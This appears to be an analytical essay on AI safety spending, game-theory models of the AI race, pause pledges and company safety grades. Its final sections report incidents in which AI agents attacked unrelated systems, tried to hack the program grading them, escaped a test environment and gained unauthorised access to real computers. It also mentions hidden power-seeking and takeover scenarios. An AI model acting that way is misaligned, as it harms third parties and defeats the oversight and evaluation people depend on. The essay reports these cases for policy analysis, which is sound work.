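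The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1 figure, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. AI also accounts for at most $10 billion of the package's $400 billion cost, so the package could pass a cost-benefit test because of its vaccines. But on their most cautious figures, the $10 billion for AI is worth spending by itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade is only 1 in 1,000, the research would need to remove just 1.5% of that risk.

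Shulman and Thornley disagree with Jones mainly about how much spending would reduce the risk. Their $400 billion is about 1.4% of a year's US GDP. On Jones's baseline assumptions, spending that much would reduce the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. Neither side has good data on this, but the first few billion dollars spent in a young field probably achieve far more per dollar than the trillions in Jones's model. Shulman and Thornley's optimism is therefore easier to defend for small budgets, and Jones's pessimism for enormous ones.

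### What concern for future generations adds

Longtermists, who give great weight to the long-run future, also want to prevent extinction because it would stop a vast number of future people from ever living. Shulman and Thornley think a government couldn't base its policy on this, because such a policy would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk and voters would reject it. But a person can think the end of humanity would be especially terrible without wanting to impoverish everyone alive.

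Longtermism would change both what is funded and how much is spent. Longtermists would fund refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges do badly on an ordinary cost-benefit test because they would save few people alive today. Longtermists would also move money from nuclear war towards AI and pandemics, because Ord thinks a nuclear war is much less likely to ruin humanity permanently (0.1% this century) than to happen at all (5%). And they would keep funding extra precautions after the benefits to people alive today no longer justified the cost.

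Shulman and Thornley expect the last of these to achieve little, because precautions overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ escapes and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and an early-warning network would halve the second. Either alone would cut the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25. Americans could pay for refuges out of ordinary generosity, since $5 per person per year comes to $1.65 billion.

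Jones's model suggests a larger role for longtermism. In one version, people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, which triples the value of survival. With the units corrected, recommended spending on a 1% risk rises from nothing to about 2.7% of GDP a year. So self-interest is enough to justify buying safety if it is cheap, but the decision may depend on how much people care about future generations if it is expensive.

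### What the world spends

Figures for actual spending are patchy, and the best cover charitable giving. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists eleven funders, whose giving adds up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Some of these numbers are rough. The bulletin doubles one funder's half-year total to get a full-year figure, and the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess based on its plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and the 2025 total leaves out Coefficient's unpublished grants.

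Even so, spending has grown enormously. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, and charitable giving alone is now about 200 times that. But the bulletin notes that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time. AI's new prominence hasn't yet brought in many new donors.

Government spending is harder to estimate. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, lists $10 million for the US AI safety institute, $100 million for the British one, $50 million for Canada's and at least €100 million for carrying out the EU's AI Act. These are commitments from 2023 and 2024, with start dates but no end dates, so we can't work out a yearly total. They also leave out research grants and military work. Governments probably aren't spending more than the charities, but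 we can't rule it out from these figures.

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety. Anthropic released some data in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6% of its research computing went to safety between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This figure covers one week and depends on how staff labelled their work. Anthropic adds that the share doesn't measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

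*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's stock-market filing that let us convert the 6% into a rough amount of money. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of the year went on serving paying customers. If everything else were research, 6% of it would be about $240 million a quarter, or nearly $1 billion a year. This probably overstates the computing spent on safety, because some of the computing served free users, but it also leaves out salaries. One company may therefore be spending about as much on safety as the largest charitable funder.

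*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 600 people in technical safety work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from a combined 400 in 2022. It lists the organisations in the field and estimates the staff of each from its website. This method misses academics and company researchers who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and probably much of China. It also counts one organisation twice and includes staff at broad institutes who mostly study other things. The count includes only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and predates the company's transfer of staff to safety. The true total could easily be several times higher, but that would still be tiny for a field with this much at stake.

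Counts of papers are worse evidence. *Safety Research & Resources* puts the share of AI publications about safety at 1–3%, but gives no method that anyone could check. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort companies' publications by title. Its list of Google DeepMind's publications came from an index of papers, but its lists for OpenAI and Anthropic came from those companies' websites, where they choose what to display. Titles are also a poor guide to how much work went into each paper.

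Spending on building AI is much better documented, because listed companies must report it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 and plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The analyst firm TrendForce forecasts that capital spending by nine American and Chinese companies will reach $957 billion in 2026 and exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

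Charitable giving for safety comes to about $1 for every $400 the four companies plan to spend on building. The comparison isn't fair, because Amazon's total includes warehouses and most data centres run services for customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Anthropic's 6% is more informative, because it compares two kinds of research inside one company. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

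Such details don't change the comparison with the economic models. One per cent of US GDP is about $280 billion a year. Even if the world actually spent ten times the charitable total on AI safety, that would be less than 0.1% of US GDP.

### From low spending to irrationality

Low spending is irrational only if more money would do enough good, and the field may not be able to use much more. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models what happens when the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders can sell their shares. In the main scenario, money for AI safety rises from $0.4 billion in 2027 to $6.8 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $0.9 billion of it well. About $20 billion piles up by 2032 before there are enough trained people and good projects to absorb it. These are assumptions rather than forecasts, and the model defines safety narrowly, with a 2025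 total less than half of the bulletin's. But the problem is plausible, because experienced people are hard to hire in a small field.

A shortage of people is a good reason not to spend $280 billion on safety research next year, but it hardly excuses the failure to train more of them earlier. In the same model, the field could use all the money by 2033. That is ten years too late for people who thought in 2023 that the danger was close, though it may be soon enough for those who expect AGI in the 2040s.

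Computing is easier to expand than staff, at least inside AI companies. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing between customers, capability research and safety research over 18 months of very fast progress. In the starting scenario, 5% of computing goes to safety and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Raising the safety share to about 15% by taking computing from customers lowers the chance to 58%, and using more of the safety computing early lowers it to 51%. These results depend on how much extra computing is assumed to help safety research. Gan assumes that doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only a fifth, so the gains come from a large increase sustained while the danger is growing.

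The extra computing could also come from capability research, which would delay better models and any good they might do. Gan finds this the cheaper source when research takes more than 64% of a company's computing. At least 73% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers. Some of that served free users, so research's share might be below 64%, but the accounts suggest that Anthropic should slow its capability research to free up computing for safety.

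Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. Christiano's method of training models on human ratings came out of work on alignment, and it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. A company's safety budget could look several times larger or smaller depending on whether such work counts as safety. Anthropic plans its computing as a single pool, so even its managers don't have exact accounts of the split. If safety research makes models more capable, some of the money spent on reducing the danger also brings it closer. A funder who worries about this could reasonably turn down a project that otherwise looks good, which would keep measured spending low.

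The best explanation for low spending is that the people who pay get little of the benefit. A donor who gives $1,000 to safety research bears the whole cost and receives about one eight-billionth of the extra safety. An AI company has more to gain, since a disaster would ruin it too, but nearly all the lives at risk are other people's. By contrast, Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed around 0.3% of those at risk. Whether or not that was the right amount, people who stayed at home were protecting themselves and their families, so they had a reason to do it without being paid. Jones suggests that a tax on AI chips might fund safety research, which would spread the cost among everyone who buys computing.

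So donors and companies can pass the effort test, judged by their own interests, while the world underspends. Governments exist partly to fix such coordination failures. The US government has less excuse than most, because Shulman and Thornley count only American lives and still find the package worth its cost. More expensive precautions would need other countries to share the cost. On the cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme with the same 0.1-point effect would cost the United States more than it was worth, but would be well worth the money for a large group of countries.

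Ord's numbers are one philosopher's judgement, but to conclude that $10 billion of AI research fails the test, an official would have to be confident that the research would lower the risk by less than 1 in 65,000. US agencies must run this kind of test before they issue a major safety rule, but Congress doesn't have to run it before deciding how much to spend on research. Shulman and Thornley point out that politicians gain few votes by preventing something most voters have never thought about.

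## Why do developers race when many of them want to slow down?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work and oversight can keep up. The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and a Google vice-president for AI safety. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research.

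*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the statement asks for the option to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Signing was also fairly safe for staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, since both companies officially endorsed the statement. It is therefore good evidence that senior people at rival companies feel trapped by competition, but weaker evidence of what most of their staff want. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would help, but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by mid-September, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that AI development needs to slow down.

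### Two games

Game theorists have two standard accounts of how rivals who would both rather slow down can end up racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, fits both into one model. Two developers each decide whether to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each scores 0. If one builds it and keeps control, that developer gains W and the other loses W. If the developer that builds it loses control, both get D, which is very bad. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

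Suppose W is 10 and D is −90, so that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the chance of losing control is 5%, a developer that races alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The full set of payoffs, with A's first, is:

| 5% chance of losing control | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B races, A gets −4.5 by racing and −14 by pausing. A should therefore race whatever B does, and so should B, and they both end up with −4.5 when they could have had 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs change if the chance of losing control is 20%:

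| 20% chance of losing control | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now A does better by pausing if B pauses, and by racing only if B races. This is called a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together, but will each go after a rabbit if they doubt the other will help.

The two games need different remedies. In the stag hunt, it is enough for an inspector to prove that B has paused, because A then prefers to pause too. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would still prefer to race after seeing that proof, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by fining whoever races or by sharing out the winner's gains.

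The game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of losing control rises above W / (W + |D|). This threshold is 10% here because losing control is assumed to be nine times as bad as winning is good. It would be 50% if the two were equal in size, and 1% if losing control were 99 times as bad. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and concludes that an agreement should be possible based on the companies' own views of the risk.

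Even in a stag hunt, the developers may not trust each other enough to pause. If the chance of losing control is 20%, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to pause. At 12%, the threshold rises to 81%. It also rises if losing the race is worse than winning is good. The two developers may also disagree about the risk. If B puts it at 5%, B will race whatever A does, so A will race too, even if A puts it at 20%.

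Promises alone don't solve this. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July statement partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge has some value in a stag hunt. But a company that secretly plans to race also gains if its rival pauses (−10 instead of −18), so it also has reason to sign.

Other models reach gloomier conclusions by treating the catastrophe differently. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes competition between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, but it scores each country by its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The score leaves out catastrophe, so a country can never gain by pausing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does include catastrophe but argues that its size makes no difference, because it hits every competitor equally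 and cancels out. In the second table, this is true only if B is racing. A then faces the same 18 points of expected catastrophe whether or not it races, so only the fear of losing affects its choice. If B has paused, catastrophe can happen only if A races, so its size matters a great deal.

The LessWrong model also leaves out any net benefit that safe superintelligence might bring the two competitors, because it assumes that the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. If safe superintelligence made both better off and the risk were low enough, both would prefer racing to pausing, so neither would be trapped in a race it wanted to stop.

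### How much safety a racing team gives up

Developers also choose how careful to be while racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's s. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between them. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

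Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at full safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. The cut also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive. As safety falls, winning is worth less because it ends in disaster more often. The teams stop gaining from further cuts at s = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

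With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it counts only a fifth of the risk that it adds. Safety then falls to 0.2. The general result is s = µ / (en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With µ still at 1, the formulas for this case and two others give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
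|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them both make disaster more likely, though extra teams can help if each knows only its own capability and µ is large. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. Surprisingly, disaster is least likely when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public and e is 1, the leader's level of safety equals its lead. If two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the lead averages a third, so average safety is also a third.

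The percentages depend heavily on µ, which nobody has measured for AI. Doubling µ to 2 would make skill count for more and corner-cutting for less, and the 50% in the first row would fall to zero.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

Competing developers may use up some of the benefit of better safety research by building more powerful systems. Suppose a developer chooses a modest system with a 10% chance of disaster over a more powerful one with a 20% chance. A breakthrough then halves both risks. The powerful system now carries the 10% risk that the developer was willing to accept before, so it builds that one, and the world is no safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that this effect, called risk compensation, can even raise the total risk in a race between states.

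In practice, a safety breakthrough is unlikely to increase risk overall. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which describes a closely related model, says that such an increase requires quite restrictive assumptions. And if a developer is already building the most powerful system it can, it has no riskier option to switch to, so a breakthrough makes it safer. Frontier AI companies aren't quite in that position, since a better alignment technique might have let OpenAI release the model it shelved in September.

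Stafford and colleagues also conclude that a competitor will cut corners if it is slightly behind and hates to lose. One that is far behind gives up, and one that is level has less need to take the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar idea with 338 people playing in pairs. Unsafe choices moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more, but they raised that player's chance of a setback, up to a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%. People played unsafely about as often with the 90% maximum as with the 60% one, but the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled if the rival had just made one.

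Despite the paper's title, the evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. All these patterns came from exploratory work done after the planned hypotheses had failed. The experiment suggests that people copy a reckless rival, but it doesn't test how they treat a danger to everyone, because the setback hit only the player who took the risk.

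### When rivals can watch and respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, whereas real companies watch each other for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. In the simplest version, the danger per unit of time is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, and the outcome depends on its size:

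| Danger per unit of time | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

Each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both race than when both pace, so the firms prefer racing if the danger is smaller than that. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps going. If the danger is between these two amounts, the firms are in something like a stag hunt, in which both prefer pacing together but neither can bring it about alone. The firms in this model care only about their profits, so the public may not want a race even when the firms do.

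Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that speeds up unnoticed builds a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out, so cheating can be worthwhile if detection takes long enough. To shorten the delay, they suggest embedded evaluators, independent safety assessors who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Armstrong and colleagues found that information is dangerous, but in their model teams can respond to what they learn only by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that cheats, which deters cheating. Their model fits AI companies better, because these companies release models every few months and can respond to each other. It would fit less well in a final sprint too short for anyone to react.

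Faster safety progress also favours pacing here, because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. This is more encouraging than what risk compensation implies.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three companies. It starts from the same assumptions as Gan's model of safety spending: 18 months of very fast progress with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the companies were under a common limit on research, set only to serve their own joint interests, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4%. None of this is a forecast, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed.

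Gan finds that requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing on safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54%. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost. Gan also finds that the race would end if every company published its discoveries immediately, since nobody could get ahead, though foreign rivals would get the discoveries too.

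*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) explains how companies could race towards something they expect to be bad for them. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and the share spent on speed rises with the number of firms. Above a certain number of firms, reaching AGI has negative expected value even for the firm that gets there, yet they all keep racing. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

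### The pressures behind the payoffs

The reward for winning is a single number in the models, but in a company it reaches managers through investors, customers and staff. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion five months later, while its revenue was growing about tenfold a year. People who bought shares at those prices need the growth to continue. Revenue also pays for computing, including for safety research, so a company that loses customers by slowing down has less money for the careful work it slowed down to do.

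Recruitment gives developers reasons both to race and to slow down. Having one of the best models helps a company hire the best alignment researchers, as Dubach notes. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points out that several prominent safety researchers left leading AI companies in 2024 because they thought the companies were putting commercial deadlines ahead of safety.

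When a company has only a small lead, even a short delay can erase it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a company pauses for six weeks, its rivals' models will be able to do tasks about 30% longer by the end of the pause. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported in March that companies were loosening their safeguards as competition increased, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions.

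Another reason to race is the belief that if a careful company slows down, a less careful one will win. Every company can believe it is more careful than the others, but they can't all be right. Even a company that is right may not have a good enough reason to race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that subsidising a safety-conscious developer doesn't reliably make a race safer unless that developer is much more careful than its competitors. The same belief about foreign rivals, especially in China, gives companies a reason to keep going even if they trust each other.

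### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders thought that competition could also spread good behaviour. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that a responsible practice is workable, and market pressure then pushes other companies to match it. He says the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can also copy Anthropic's published safety techniques. When a recruit says they joined because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in it. Customers and the media can have the same effect.

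The strategy's weak point is that it works best for the leading company. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks the approach is justified because Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

*Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition fixes the safety problems that upset customers. A developer loses business if its chatbot invents facts, but not if its model behaves perfectly until it has a chance to seize power. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* makes the more serious charge that Anthropic's founders sped up the whole field. The company moved from internal research and cautious demonstrations to selling its models to Amazon and the military.

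Most of the models support the critics. In the worked example from *Racing to the Precipice*, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, and in Gan's model, companies race harder when there are more of them. But the entrants in these models are no more careful than their competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious newcomer can make its competitors more careful too. Their example is a government project that puts safety ahead of speed and, unlike Anthropic, has no investors to satisfy.

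Neither side has much direct evidence. The recruitment story comes from the person with the most reason to believe it, and a rival that shows interest in a practice may never adopt it. Companies that adopt similar safety policies may be responding to the same governments or frightening incidents. The critics can't observe a world without Anthropic, in which its founders might have built the same models at OpenAI, and OpenAI and Google would have competed anyway. Anthropic is clearly a serious competitor in the race, but nobody knows how much its entry shortened the timeline.

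The race to the top probably works for practices that are easy to copy. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and later that month six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that advocated similar steps, although the government's involvement may have mattered more than Anthropic's example. Slowing down is much harder to spread, because a company that slows down gives its rivals an advantage that they lose if they follow. Amodei seems to recognise this. His plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators on its own but leaves limits on the speed of progress to coordination between companies, and some of that coordination would be legally difficult without the government's help.

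## Do AI companies act on their own warnings?

Anthropic has written its misgivings about the AI race into the document it uses to shape its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026) says that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure and more thought about whether AI systems have moral status. The passage, from a part about Claude's wellbeing, addresses Claude directly and apologises for any unnecessary harm Anthropic may be doing to it. It says that competition, lack of time and immature science limit what the company can do, but that Anthropic still takes "full responsibility" for its actions.

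Anthropic therefore accepts much of what critics say about the industry. Unlike many of them, it thinks it should take part, which Askell and Carlsmith call "a calculated bet" that makes sense if powerful AI is coming regardless. Stating this position takes the company very little money or effort, so we can learn more from what AI companies do when a precaution is expensive or slows them down.

### The September call to slow down

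The warnings became more specific during 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic said AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, and asked for a global agreement to slow or temporarily pause development of new frontier models. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. The same day Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", credited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and promised 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

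Six days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI models are doing more of the work of building their successors. Unchecked, this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

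Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people much. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can study today's models to see what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but it doesn't cover security. A company could have used extra time in 2023 to protect its models from theft, and Anthropic is still doing that work now.

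*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours one Saturday. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators. Other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety by themselves.

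On 15 September Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Huang all spoke at Dreamforce, a business software conference in San Francisco. Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026) reports that Altman called it dangerous for a company to say it will slow down only if its rivals do, because each company is responsible for its own safety. He described the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment as a wake-up call. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been talking privately for weeks and had begun to discuss a permanent industry safety body.

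Huang disagreed. He sees safety as an engineering problem and thinks a company that doesn't trust its system should hold it back and fix it, without the whole industry slowing down. He also opposes new regulation because, he argues, markets and existing product liability law already punish companies for defective products. Huang has a financial interest in this view, since Nvidia makes more money when AI companies buy more chips. His argument is still good for defects that customers notice and can sue over, but it is much weaker for the disasters that Amodei describes. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and courts might not exist after an AI takeover.

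Amodei also argued at Dreamforce that slowing down does not have to ruin AI companies. He estimated that businesses get only 5–10% of the value that existing models could give them, so AI companies would still have plenty to sell even if models stopped improving. This argument is stronger if companies slow down together, because customers of a company that slows down alone can move to a rival with a better model.

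### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies' safety practices twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The reviewers were David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Robert Trager, Yi Zeng and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Each reviewer judged the companies against an absolute standard and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results.

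The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The table gives overall grades and grades for two of these domains.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ | B- |
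| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | D- |

Every company's grade for existential safety is its lowest or joint lowest. The reviewers acknowledged some constructive attempts, such as Google DeepMind's commitments to monitor its models, but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also doubted the value of studying a model's internal workings or reading its written reasoning for signs of trouble, because "detection is not prevention". They objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

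The Future of Life Institute is an advocate as well as an examiner. It published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and in early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Some of its reviewers had also taken sides before they saw the evidence. Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for regulation. A panel less worried about AI might have given all the companies higher grades, but there is less reason to think it would have ranked them very differently.

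The method has other weaknesses. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers agreed with each other. The Index also relies heavily on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. Ten of the 37 indicators are about information sharing and only four are about existential safety, which helps explain how Anthropic can earn a C+ overall but a D+ for existential safety. The overall grades are therefore a poor guide to whether companies are ready for superintelligence. The evidence also ends before the companies disclosed a series of incidents that summer and took most of their recent precautions.

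### The promise to pause

Separately from its grades, the Future of Life Institute's Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the industry's voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative.

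In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the main justification as a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all frontier developers do and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

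Most models of racing support the claim that one company achieves little by slowing down alone. But the board member's comparison to Odysseus counts against the decision. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would be tempted later. Likewise, a promise to pause is most useful when competition makes pausing hard, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when that happened. Nine months later it delayed a model by itself, so slowing down alone must have been possible. But outsiders could have accused Anthropic of breaking the old promise, whereas now the company decides whether to pause and for how long.

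OpenAI has also reportedly closed its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophic harm. Other teams may have taken over that work, but the closure leaves one fewer group whose main job is to raise such concerns.

### Incidents that the companies had reason to expect

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning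 and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic had described both faults in its published reports on earlier models, so it knew that its models might behave this way. It still ran them without safeguards in an environment that turned out to be open to the internet. A company can check a network connection or keep out amateur hackers without any agreement with its rivals. Altman's comment about responsibility fits these failures, including OpenAI's own.

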